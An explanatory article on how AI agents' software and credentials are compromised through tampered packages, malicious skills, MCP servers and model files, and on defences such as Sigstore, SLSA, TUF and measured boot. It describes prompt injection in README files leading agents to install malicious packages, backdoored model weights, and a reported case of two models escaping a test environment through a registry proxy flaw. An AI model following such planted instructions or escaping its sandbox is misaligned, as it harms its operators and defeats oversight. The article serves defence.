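# Protecting AI agent software and identities from tampered releases and stolen keys

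## How AI agent software and identities are compromised

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as editing files, running commands, querying databases and sending messages, and carries them out through other software. Most of that software comes from people the agent's operator has never met. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, cite measurements by the company Synopsys showing that open-source components make up about 80% of the code in a typical codebase. Besides the usual libraries, an agent needs a model, tool programs and written instructions. To act on anything outside its own machine, it also needs an identity, which in practice is a collection of keys and tokens that other services accept.

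An attacker can compromise an agent's software or its identity. If the attacker tampers with a release (a published version of software), the agent that installs it runs the attacker's code. An attacker who steals a key or token can impersonate the agent, or the developer who makes its software, from any computer and without further access to the agent. Deleting a tampered release does not cancel a token that the release has already sent to the attacker, so someone has to cancel the token as well.

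### What an agent loads

Take a coding agent that a company runs to fix bugs in its own product. It may load all of the following:

- Framework packages, the libraries that run the loop between the model and its tools, such as LangChain or Microsoft's Agent Framework. They come from a registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript.
- A model gateway, which passes requests on to several model providers and holds the keys for them. LiteLLM, whose releases attackers have tampered with, is one.
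- Container images, which bundle an application with the operating-system and language libraries it needs.
- Model files, which hold the trained weights and often come from the registry Hugging Face.
- Skills, which are bundles of instructions that may include code.
- MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to the agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

Some model file formats can carry programs as well as data. Vuksan (2026), in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, describes malicious models that ReversingLabs, a company that sells this kind of inspection, found on Hugging Face in early 2025. The attackers used pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens the file, and packed the payload in an archive type that the platform's scanner could not open. The payload gave them a command line on the victim's computer. A model's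 weights can also contain a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a rare input triggers it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that such a model can pass standard functional tests.

A skill is a folder that, under Agent Skills' *Specification*, must contain a SKILL.md file with a name, a description and instructions, and may also contain scripts. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the agent puts every installed skill's name and description into its prompt at start-up, reads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them, and can run a bundled script without reading it. A skill can therefore influence the model through its instructions or run code the model hasn't read. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit the rest.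 An audit on the day of installation may not be enough, because an update can silently change a skill that was harmless, as *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) notes. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had cloned existing skills and added credential-stealing code later. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, though that count does not show how many machines ran the malicious version.

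Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can be remote services or processes on the user's own machine. The protocol's design documents require that a server should not see the whole conversation or look into other servers, but that rule governs only messages within the protocol. A local server is also an ordinary downloaded program, and MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns that it runs with the same privileges as the application that started it. In the document's sample attack, a single start-up line in a configuration file launches a package and then sends the user's private SSH key, a login key for other computers, to a website.

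### Hashes, signatures, certificates and tokens

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, requires that it be infeasible to find an input that matches a hash chosen in advance, or two different inputs with the same hash. A developer who recorded a package's hash in March can therefore check in November whether the registry still serves the same file.

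A hash identifies a file's content but not its author. To prove authorship, a publisher uses a digital signature, which requires a pair of keys: a private signing key that the publisher keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. For a file m and a hash function H, the publisher computes a signature s = Sign(private key, H(m)). Anyone can then run Verify(public key, H(m), s), which succeeds only if s came from the matching private key and m has not changed. For example, a hospital that copies a release from an unfamiliar server can check it with the maintainer's public key, no matter who runs the server.

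A valid signature shows that the holder of some private key signed the file, but not who that holder is. NIST notes that anyone can generate a valid key pair, sign a message and claim that the President of the United States signed it. A certificate can identify the holder because it is a statement, signed by an authority that the verifier already trusts, that a given public key belongs to a given owner. For example, a certificate for Microsoft's public key lets a Windows computer attribute the signature on a driver to Microsoft.

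Most agents prove who they are with a bearer token, which is simpler than a signing key. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use in the same ways as any other holder. For example, if an agent uses a GitHub token to open a private repository, anyone who copies the token from the agent's settings file can open it too. The agent must send the token with every request, whereas a signing key can stay where it is because only signatures need to be sent. Expiry limits the damage. The access token in Jones and Hardt's sample response lasts an hour, after which a copy of that token alone is useless.

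### From source code to action

The company's coding agent depends on a framework package, which passes through several stages before the agent runs. *Supply chain threats*, part of SLSA, an industry framework for build security, gives a known attack for most of these stages.

An agent's software starts in a source repository, where developers write and review code. Anyone who has permission to commit or breaks into the server can add malicious code, which the official build then turns into an official release. SLSA cites a contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap who committed a change that redirected funds, and an intruder who added two commits on the PHP language's own server.

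Attackers can also target the release pipeline, the automated system that builds, signs and publishes a release from the source. An attacker who controls it can add code that appears in no repository, so reviewing the source won't reveal it. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, an implant on the build platform inserted malicious behaviour during each build. The pipeline is also a good target because it usually has access to the signing key or the registry token.

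An attacker who has only a publishing credential can upload a file directly, bypassing the source and the pipeline. Attackers did this to CodeCov, a code-testing service, with leaked credentials. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which route an attacker took. On November 17, 2026, malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package appeared on PyPI at 20:35 and 21:08 UTC. Both were gone by 21:30. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read et al., 2026), published the same day, said that nobody had confirmed the root cause. It put the package's normal traffic at about 41,000 downloads a week. At that rate, the malicious versions would have been downloaded a little over 200 times in 55 minutes, assuming every download took the newest version.

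Many users never download directly from the registry, but get files through mirrors, company proxies or removable media. Kalu and Davis argue that a registry's access controls do not protect a file after it leaves the registry. Whoever runs the intermediate server could replace it. SLSA cites a researcher who ran mirrors for several popular registries and could have served malicious packages from them. Proxies can also have vulnerabilities of their own. Vuksan recounts that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability in a registry proxy, which the testers had provided so that the models could install tools.

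During installation, a person or the agent names a package, and the installer fetches it along with everything it depends on. An attacker can exploit this step without breaking into anything, and may only need to register a package name that resembles a popular one. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a finding that the average npm package implicitly trusts 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Each dependency has its own supply chain with the same weak points, so an attacker can target the least guarded one.

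Once installed, the code runs with the agent's permissions, sometimes before the agent uses it. The malicious agent-framework releases placed a small file where Python loads start-up instructions. Read and colleagues found that the stealer therefore ran every time Python started in that environment, even if no program imported the package.

In the last step, the malicious code steals credentials that the running process can access. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that the code collected credentials for Azure, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions. Azure is Microsoft's cloud, and the other two services run release pipelines. A thief with credentials for those pipelines may be able to tamper with software that the victim publishes, so one tampered release can lead to others.

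### Why agents raise the stakes

These attacks all predate AI, and human developers did not usually install software carefully either. Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment in which lookalike packages were installed 45,334 times in two weeks. Agents increase the risk mainly because of what they hold and how they decide what to install.

Operators give agents broad access because an agent that can reach more is more useful. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), an engineering agent comes across API keys, database passwords, cloud access keys, service tokens and SSH keys. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that many frameworks come with instructions to keep keys in environment variables, which are unencrypted settings that a program receives when it starts and passes on to the programs it launches. In the coding agents that *Ring-0 by Default*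 (2026) examined, every tool process, sub-agent and MCP server inherited the credentials, and any other process under the same user account could read them. *MCP-38* (2026) concludes more generally that a compromised agent can reach any credential its user can reach.

Available counts suggest that long-lived secrets are normal. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. The same paper cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, 2,117 of them valid. These figures describe published code, and private deployments may handle secrets more carefully. However, the one audit in *Caging the Agents* (2026), from healthcare, found agent credentials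 scattered across shell start-up files, project folders and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. The remedy was a separate program that holds the keys and adds them to the agent's requests. An attacker who compromises the agent can still send requests through that program but cannot steal the keys.

Stolen agent credentials are also hard to trace and disruptive to revoke. *Agent Authenticator* points out that services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person it works for, so a thief's activity may appear in the logs as that person's. The Model Context Protocol's guidance notes that if one broad token serves every task, revoking it stops all of the work.

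Agents also install software without anyone checking the command first. Bagmar and Saraf planted attacks in ordinary project documents, such as README files and lists of requirements, and asked agents to set up the projects without mentioning security. They used twelve scenarios and nine pairings of a model with a harness (the software that runs the model's commands). They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing. The agents corrected obvious misspellings such as "tranformers" in nearly every run, but sometimes missed plausible variants such as "azurecore" for "azure-core". Almost every pairing missed packages from an untrusted registry.

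The harness affected detection as much as the model did. With the same model and an untrusted registry on the local machine, one harness caught the attack in 10 of 10 runs and another in 9 of 30. With an external registry, the first caught it in 0 of 10 runs and the second in 10 of 10. These results give little reason to trust an agent's judgement about sources, whichever model it uses. A fixed check of names, sources and versions before installation closed most of the gap.

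Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) cites research that collected more than 200,000 such names, many of them recurring. An attacker can register a recurring name and wait for an agent to install the package. Agents can also add dependencies without running an install command. *YUL* (2026), a proposal for checking what coding agents write, notes that they often type a version straight into a GitHub Actions file, where a check on install commands will miss it.

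Finally, agents read text from strangers and act on it. A README, a bug report or a web page can contain instructions, and the model can't reliably distinguish them from its operator's. Vuksan reports that attackers in a campaign ReversingLabs ties to a North Korean group wrote package documentation to be more convincing to an AI assistant than to a human, and that in one case a coding agent added the malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading project. Operators can require a person to approve each step, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* cautions that approval slows the work and may become ineffective when requests come too often.

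Defenders who do not want to rely on the agent's judgement, or on a tired reviewer's, need evidence that a machine can check. To check where code came from, they can use signatures, provenance records (signed statements of which source and pipeline produced a release) and transparency logs (public records of signatures in which anyone can detect a deletion). Measured boot provides evidence of what a machine is running by having a chip record a hash of each component the computer loads as it starts. This evidence matters most when a service must decide whether to trust the agent on the other end of a connection.

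## What software signing and verification guarantee

Every method of signing software depends on assumptions about who can use a key, who runs the servers and what the user checks. If they hold, a valid signature shows where a release came from. An attacker can defeat this guarantee by making any one of these assumptions false, without breaking the cryptography.

### A stored signing key

In the oldest design, a publisher generates one key pair, keeps the private key for years and signs every release with it. LiteLLM, a model gateway, signs its container images this way. Anyone can check an image with Cosign, a free signing tool, and the public key in LiteLLM's source repository.

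A valid signature shows that the publisher signed exactly this file, provided that only the publisher can sign with the private key and the user has the right public key. A thief who copies the private key can sign malware that passes the same check for as long as users trust the key. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) treats an attacker who can make the publisher's server sign arbitrary files as equivalent to one who has stolen the key, because users cannot tell the two apart. A hardware keystore signs files without releasing the key, so it prevents an attacker from copying the key but not from making the server sign arbitrary files.

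A user can also end up with the wrong public key. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* gives two addresses for the project's key. One contains the hash of the commit that introduced the key, and nobody can change a commit without changing its hash. The other contains a release tag, which can be moved to a different commit, so that address is safe only while the repository's tag protection works. A certificate authority can vouch for a key instead, but then the user depends on the authority being careful. Samuel and colleagues recount that VeriSign, one such authority, once issued a certificate in Microsoft's name to an attacker who claimed to work there.

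Replacing a stolen key is difficult when users trust only that key. After an intruder reached the Fedora Linux project's signing server in 2008, Fedora sent users a new key in a package signed with the old key. If the intruder had obtained the old key, he could have sent users his own replacement the same way.

### Keyless signing

*Establishing Provenance Before Coding* traces newer designs to the trouble developers had with managing keys and linking them to identities. Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a free public signing service, removes the stored key altogether. Signing takes four steps:

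1. The signer logs in to an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and receives an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of who logged in. A release pipeline can obtain a token for itself, with no person involved.
2. The signer's software creates a new key pair in memory. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the public key to the identity for a few minutes. It also records the certificate in a public log.
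4. The software signs the release and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a second public log, which returns a signed timestamp. The software can then discard the private key.

The certificate expires long before most people install the release, but a user only needs to know that the signing happened while the certificate was valid, which Rekor's timestamp shows. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, short lifetimes also mean that Fulcio does not have to revoke certificates.

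Sigstore's *Threat Model* states the guarantee narrowly: the signer successfully logged in with a given identity at a given time. It doesn't follow that the login was legitimate or that the software is any good. The design assumes that the signer's account, the identity provider and Fulcio are all sound. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* describes the change as a move from keys that developers manage to credentials that outside services issue. An attacker therefore has different targets, which the project's threat analysis compares:

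| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| One signer's account | Sign anything that users trust that account to sign | The signer may spot the log entries; the provider may restore the account |
| An identity provider | Sign as any of its users | Those users may spot the log entries |
| Fulcio | Sign as anyone, from any provider | Log entries; Sigstore's offline root keys can revoke Fulcio |
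| Rekor | Make a late signature look timely, or deny that a valid one exists | Monitors may notice; the root keys can replace Rekor |
| Sigstore's root keys | Pose as every Sigstore service | Monitors may notice, but the administrators cannot recover |

Most entries in the last column depend on someone monitoring for misuse. Fulcio does not check its own log, so signers have to search it for certificates they never requested, which a Sigstore tool can do automatically. Even a prompt alert comes after the attacker has signed a release, and an agent may already have installed it.

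### How a log proves that it contains an entry

Rekor is useful only if people can check it without downloading the whole log. It stores its entries in a Merkle tree, which reduces any number of entries to a single hash. For a log with eight entries, the server hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one. Rekor signs this last hash, called the root, together with a timestamp.

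To prove that entry 3 is in this tree, the server sends the user three hashes: that of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The user already has entry 3 and can therefore compute its hash, h3, and then:

- h34 = H(h3, h4)
- h1234 = H(h12, h34)
- root = H(h1234, h5678)

If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. The operator would have to break the hash function to fake a proof for a missing entry.

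Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Three hashes are enough for 8 entries, four are enough for 16, and n entries need about log2(n). A log with a billion entries needs 30 hashes, which take up 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

An inclusion proof does not show that everyone sees the same log. A dishonest operator could show a victim a tree containing a forged entry and show a different tree to the person whose identity the forger used. Monitors guard against this by comparing the roots they receive and checking that each new tree still contains all the old entries. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore for AI models because, it says, such split views are impossible. According to Sigstore's own analysis, however, an attacker who controls a log and all its monitors could split the view without detection.

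### One verification from start to finish

Sigstore gives a worked example with ristretto, a library on Maven Central, the main registry for Java. The user downloads the library and a small accompanying file, called a bundle, which holds the signature, the certificate and the evidence from the log. Before running Cosign, the user must decide what to expect: a signature from Sigstore's public service, made by a GitHub pipeline in the repository leplusorg/ristretto. The check then goes as follows:

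1. Compute the hash of the downloaded library.
2. Check the signature against that hash, with the public key in the certificate. This fails if anyone has changed the library since the signing.
3. Check that Fulcio issued the certificate. Cosign gets Fulcio's public key through a separate channel, because an attacker who had taken over Fulcio could supply a false one.
4. Compare the identity provider and the identity in the certificate with the expected ones.
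5. Check that the logs contain the certificate and the signature, and that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

An attacker can open a free GitHub account, put a malicious copy of ristretto in it and sign the copy through Sigstore. The hash and signature will match, Fulcio will have issued the certificate, and the logs will contain the entries. Only the fourth step, checking the signer's identity, will fail. A user who skips it learns only that someone with an account signed the file.

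An identity check can also fail if it is too broad. Cosign accepts patterns as well as exact names, and a pattern that matches every account beginning with "leplusorg" would also accept "leplusorg-tools", which a stranger could register.

Users need some way to learn which identity should have signed a package. The Python Software Foundation publishes a table of the release manager's email address and identity provider for each signed version of Python, which Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* presents as a model. Where no such list exists, a user can accept the first identity seen for a package and treat any later change as a warning. This protects existing users if the package is taken over, but not someone whose first download is malicious.

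### Trusted publishing

Registries must also decide whose uploads to accept. For years, maintainers proved their identity with a long-lived bearer token, which they often stored in the release pipeline. Trusted publishing removes the need for that token. A maintainer first tells PyPI which repository and workflow (the file of instructions that a pipeline follows) may publish the package. At release time, the pipeline obtains an identity token that names its repository and workflow, and sends it to PyPI. If the token matches a registered publisher, PyPI returns an upload token that is valid for 15 minutes.

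Trusted publishing leaves no long-lived upload token for an attacker to find on a maintainer's laptop. It assumes that the identity provider is honest and that only trusted people can change or start the workflow. The short-lived token it uses is still a bearer token, so malicious code inside the publishing job could use it immediately. According to PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*, one upload token can cover several packages if they have all registered the same publisher.

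Even with trusted publishing, a thief who takes over a developer's GitHub account can still publish a malicious package if that developer can commit freely to the repository. According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, anyone with that access can also change the publishing workflow by default. The attempt has to go through the pipeline and may leave traces there. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, therefore goes too far when it claims that trusted publishing eliminates uploads with stolen credentials and that nobody can use a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package. PyPI advises projects to require a second person's approval for each release, and to build and publish in separate jobs so that less code can reach the publishing token.

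PyPI recognises a publisher on the code-hosting site GitLab by its account name. If the owner deletes the account and a stranger registers the same name, PyPI will accept the stranger's tokens. A project that removes a maintainer must also review its publishers, because any that the maintainer registered will remain.

Trusted publishing authenticates an upload only to the registry. Someone who downloads the package gets no evidence of where the upload came from unless the registry also passes on a record of it.

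### Provenance records

A provenance record supplies that evidence. It identifies a release by its hash and states which platform built it, from which source and with which settings. SLSA's *Build* track grades these records by how hard they are to forge:

- Level 0 requires no record.
- Level 1 requires a record, which may be unsigned. It catches honest mistakes, such as a build from the wrong commit, but an attacker can easily forge it.
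- Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign the record, so that users can detect tampering after the build.
- Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds from one another and to keep the key that signs the records away from the build steps, which the project controls.

SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* shows why builds should be isolated from each other. On a platform that reuses its machines, an attacker can run a build that replaces "make", a common build tool, with a malicious version. The next project built on that machine uses the malicious tool, so its release contains malware even though its provenance record correctly identifies the untampered source. A platform that starts every build on a clean machine prevents this.

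Like an identity, a record is useful only to someone who knows what it should contain. SLSA's *Build* guidance tells users to compare the platform, source repository and build settings with expected values. If a package should come from good/my-package and the record lists evilfork/my-package, the user's software rejects it. It should also reject unfamiliar settings, since a single compiler option can change what a program does.

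Users must reject releases that have no signed record, because an attacker with a stolen upload token could otherwise leave the record out. Logging requirements are also stricter for these records than for ordinary signatures. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for its signed records calls for inclusion proofs from both of Sigstore's logs before anyone treats a record as verified.

If the build platform is sound, a SLSA Level 3 record shows that the release was built from the stated source by the stated process. An insider at the platform could defeat this protection. Malicious code in the source or a dependency would also get through, because the record would be accurate even though the release was harmful. SLSA 1.0 left out attacks on the source, and SLSA 1.2 added a separate Source Track for them.

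in-toto, an open framework whose statement format SLSA uses, can cover more steps than the build. A project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps, such as review, testing and packaging, and the keys that may sign for each. Whoever carries out a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out, and the user's software checks that the steps connect. A thief with one key can falsify only the step it covers. If that is the last step before release, however, one key is enough to ship malware, unless the layout requires several people to repeat the step and get the same result.

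### Separate roles and several keys

A correct signature on an old release remains correct after someone finds a security hole in it. An attacker who controls a mirror can therefore serve the old version, or hide the existence of a new one, without forging anything. The Update Framework, usually shortened to TUF, addresses both this problem and key theft by dividing authority among four roles:

- The root role lists the keys for all the roles and how many signatures each role needs.
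- The targets role lists the hash and size of every file that users may install. It can delegate some of the files to other people's keys.
- The snapshot role lists the current version of every targets list, so that an attacker cannot combine lists from different dates.
- The timestamp role identifies the latest snapshot in a statement that soon expires. A client that stops receiving fresh statements knows that something is wrong.

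The keys are separate because they face different risks. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that a server must re-sign the timestamp file often, so its key normally stays online, where an intruder is most likely to reach it. The root keys can stay offline because their holders rarely need them.

TUF assumes that the client starts with the right root keys and that the attacker holds too few keys to sign for the important roles. Under these assumptions, an attacker who controls a mirror can block updates, but the client will notice. Samuel and colleagues, who designed TUF, analyzed what else an attacker could do with stolen keys. The timestamp key alone lets the attacker hide updates until other signed files expire. With the snapshot keys as well, the attacker can mix files from different dates. To deliver malicious updates, the attacker needs the timestamp, snapshot and targets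 keys, or just the root keys. In practice, preventing malicious updates depends mostly on protecting the targets keys, because many projects keep the timestamp and snapshot keys on a server that signs automatically.

Unlike Sigstore, TUF typically leaves key management to developers, but its design accounts for an attacker who has taken every online server and key, according to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*. Sigstore also uses TUF to distribute its own public keys.

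TUF can make each role harder to take over by requiring several signatures. Under a k-of-n rule, a client accepts a file only if at least k of the role's n keys have signed it. Suppose a role has three keys and an attacker steals each of them, independently, with probability 0.05. If the rule is two of three, the attacker needs exactly two keys or all three, and the probability of getting them is:

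3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725

That is about a seventh of the risk of relying on one key. If any one of the three keys were enough, the risk would rise to 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14. Trusting several certificate authorities raises users' risk in the same way, because a false certificate from any one of them will pass.

The improvement depends on the thefts being independent. If all three keys are on one server, and a break-in that exposes them has a 0.05 chance of happening, the risk is 0.05, the same as with one key. Partial dependence can be nearly as bad. If each key still has a 0.05 chance of theft, but a single event with probability 0.04, such as the discovery of a flaw in the software that generated the keys, exposes all three, then the chance of losing at least two is about 0.0403, assuming the thefts are otherwise independent. Samuel and colleagues caution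 that the probability of a key's compromise is hard to determine, so these numbers illustrate the effect of dependence and do not estimate any real project's risk.

An attacker who compromises a release pipeline may not have to steal the signing keys. If two maintainers sign whatever the pipeline gives them, both will sign the attacker's malware. A second signature adds protection when the second signer uses a different machine and checks the release separately. Sigstore divides its root keys among five holders from different companies and universities, and requires three signatures to change its top-level keys.

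### Reproducible builds

A second signer needs a way to check a release before signing it, but a compiled program is hard to inspect. Reproducible builds solve this because anyone who starts from the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same file. An independent party can therefore rebuild a release and compare its hash with the published one. Ordinary builds often differ because the tools insert the current time or process files in varying order, so developers have to remove these differences to make a build reproducible.

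If the hashes match and the rebuilder is honest, everything in the release came from the source and build tools. An attacker who tampers with the official pipeline must therefore also tamper with every rebuilder the user consults. Comparing hashes would expose an implant like the one in SolarWinds's build platform, but not malicious code in the source, or in a compiler or dependency that every rebuilder uses, because every rebuilder would reproduce it. SLSA accepts a later reproducible build as one way for a platform to generate a trustworthy provenance record.

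Pure Python packages are simpler to check because they contain readable source files. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends downloading a package without installing it and comparing its contents with the tagged source. In March 2026, attackers uploaded malicious LiteLLM releases to PyPI while the code on GitHub stayed clean, so this comparison would have revealed the difference.

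### Signed model files

A model usually consists of many files, and changing a small one can matter as much as changing the weights. A tokenizer file, for example, controls how text becomes the numbers that the model processes. The model-signing format of OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, therefore covers the files as a group. The signing tool hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The user's tool recomputes every hash and compares it with the manifest, so the check will fail if someone swaps in a tokenizer from another model, even if that model was also signed.

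Version 1.0 of the software came out in April 2025. It works with stored keys, certificates or Sigstore, and inherits the assumptions of whichever the publisher chooses. With Sigstore, the user again has to supply the expected identity and provider, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show.

A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the signer published. This is useful because, as OpenSSF notes, the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it. The signature does not show how the model behaves. If an attacker plants a backdoor through the training data before the publisher signs the model, the signature is still valid. Sharif, in a proposal for a broader standard, notes that Sigstore's signatures cover model files at rest but not the training data or the model's answers. If a volunteer compresses a model to run on a laptop, the files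 change and the original signature no longer applies, so the user must decide whether to trust the volunteer.

### Checks before an agent installs anything

Kalu and Davis argue for having AI agents automatically verify a component's signature before adding it, which would leave a record that people can audit. Signatures would also make it harder to impersonate a trusted publisher, even for an attacker who uses AI to produce fake packages in bulk. Their position paper includes no experiment, so it gives reasons for these checks but does not measure how many attacks they would stop.

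Signing can be redundant when a user downloads directly from a well-defended registry, which has already authenticated the publisher. But in 2013 an attacker broke into RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, and its staff had to rebuild the service and verify the packages. In 2016 a bug there could have let someone replace certain packages. A signature that the user checks against the publisher's identity would expose such a replacement, as long as the publisher's key was not on the registry's server.

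Signing authenticates malicious code as readily as good code, and attackers have distributed malware with valid signatures. Kalu and Davis give the example of solana-py, a package that appeared on PyPI in 2022, posed as the legitimate solana library and stole users' cryptocurrency keys. Its publisher could have added a valid signature from their own account, so an agent that picked the wrong name would still have found a correctly signed package.

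The check stops such a package only if it refuses every package for which the operator has not approved an identity. This rule blocks solana-py along with every harmless package that nobody has reviewed. If the check instead accepts the first identity presented for a name that is not on its list, the agent installs solana-py. The operator also has to keep the list where the agent cannot edit it. Otherwise, instructions in a malicious README could lead the agent to install a package and list that package's signer as the expected one, and the check would pass.

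With a strict list, an attacker can no longer succeed just by registering a new name, and has to take over an approved identity or get malicious code past the people who control it. The list takes work to maintain, because every dependency needs an entry and one package may bring in dozens. SLSA recommends that registries do much of this work by recording each package's expected source and checking it at upload, which would protect users who configure nothing. Users who rely only on the registry's check are still exposed if an attacker takes over the registry.

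## What measured boot and hardware attestation guarantee

A valid signature on a release does not show which release a machine is running, and anyone who has copied the signing key can forge one. Security hardware can help with both problems through two functions that people often confuse. A hardware keystore uses a private key on request without letting anyone copy it. Hardware attestation proves to a remote party what software a machine has loaded. One common chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), can do both, but using it for one does not provide the other. A server running malware can still hold a key that nobody can copy, and an agent's tokens may sit in a plain text file even on a server that proves it loaded only approved software.

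### Keys that nobody can copy

A hardware keystore generates a key pair internally and gives out only the public half. A program that needs a signature sends the keystore a hash and gets the signature back. A developer's keystore might be a smart card or a USB token. Most modern PCs contain one called a TPM, and a company may run a larger one, called a hardware security module, that many servers share.

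The same arrangement can prove identity. *RFC 9683* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay), a guide to checking routers and similar equipment, describes a TPM that leaves the factory with its own key pair and a certificate bearing the device's serial number. To test the device, the other side sends a random number, which the device signs and returns. A recording of the exchange can't be reused, because the next random number will be different. An agent that logged in this way would have no long-lived bearer token to lose, although the service might still give it a short-lived one afterwards.

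Private keys for publicly trusted code-signing certificates, which operating systems accept without any set-up by the user, must be protected by certified hardware. The CA/Browser Forum (2022), a group of certificate authorities and software companies, voted for this rule, which took effect on June 1, 2023. Until then, only "extended validation" certificates, for which the authority examines the buyer more closely, required such hardware, and buyers of ordinary certificates could generate the key in software. Entrust's *CA/Browser Forum updates requirements for code signing certificate private keys* (2022) says the rule changed because a key made in software is easy to pass around, which increases the risk of compromise.

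Under the CA/Browser Forum's current rules, a software publisher can keep its signing key in its own certified device, use a cloud service that keeps the key in such a device, or use a signing service that holds the key and signs on the publisher's behalf. The certificate authority must check that the publisher uses one of these options. The best evidence is a hardware attestation, backed by the manufacturer's certificate, that the device generated the key in a form nobody can export. But the authority may also accept an auditor's report, or simply an agreement in which the publisher promises to use a signing service.

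The rule applies to certificate authorities, so it does not cover publishers who never buy a certificate. It does not require LiteLLM, for example, to keep its signing key in hardware.

An intruder on a build server can still have a keystore sign malware, but only while connected, whereas a thief who has copied a key can sign without a connection. If the keystore is in the cloud, the release pipeline needs a credential to reach it, and a thief may steal that credential instead. The Forum requires signing services to authenticate every request, and requires publishers who use a cloud keystore to log every operation on it. The publisher can use the log to find out which files a thief signed, but only after the thief has signed them.

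### Secure boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Built-in firmware loads a boot loader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel then starts everything else. Malware that gets into an early stage controls all the later ones, so a virus scanner that starts last may never detect it.

Under secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next one and refuses to run it if the signature is not acceptable. Under measured boot, as *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* explains, each stage only records a hash of the next one in a trusted place such as the TPM. It then runs that next stage whatever the hash is, leaving the record for someone else to judge later.

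If a company's server starts an old kernel with a known security hole, secure boot will allow it unless someone has revoked the kernel, because the vendor's signature is still correct. Measured boot will allow it too, but the company's security team can later recognise the old kernel's hash and keep that server away from the customer database. Juniper, the network equipment maker, notes that a machine can use both methods at once. The TPM then also records which keys and settings secure boot used, so the security team can notice if someone has added a key.

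### The register formula

The TPM keeps its record in a few registers, called platform configuration registers. They return to their starting value only when the hardware resets, and software cannot write to them directly. It can only extend them, which means mixing a new measurement into the existing value:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Here H is a hash function and ‖ means that the second item follows the first. For a machine that loads firmware, a boot loader and a kernel, starting from a register R0 full of zeros, the sequence is:

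- R1 = H(R0 ‖ H(firmware))
- R2 = H(R1 ‖ H(loader))
- R3 = H(R2 ‖ H(kernel))

R3 depends on all three components and on their order. Real hashes are too long to work by hand, so a simplified example shows the effect with small numbers. The hashes of the firmware, loader and kernel are 12, 30 and 45. Each step multiplies the old value by 7, adds the component's number and keeps the last two digits, in place of the outer hash.

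| What the machine loads | First value | Second value | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware (12), loader (30), kernel (45) | 12 | 14 | 43 |
| The same, with an altered loader (31) | 12 | 15 | 50 |
| Firmware (12), kernel (45), loader (30) | 12 | 29 | 33 |

The altered loader cannot keep itself out of the record, because the firmware measures it before running it. Once running, though, it can report a false hash for whatever it loads next. In the toy version, it could report 38 as the kernel's hash, and since 7 × 15 + 38 = 143, the register would end at 43, the same value as after an unaltered boot. A real hash function prevents this because nobody can feasibly work out which input would produce the desired result. Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, give this one-way property as the reason that software cannot remove a measurement. The older TPM 1.2 is weaker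 here because it supports only SHA-1, for which researchers have found different inputs with the same hash, so Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0.

No earlier code exists to measure the code that takes the first measurement in the chain. If an attacker can change that code, every later measurement is suspect. To guard against this, manufacturers can make the code permanent or design the device to accept only signed updates to it.

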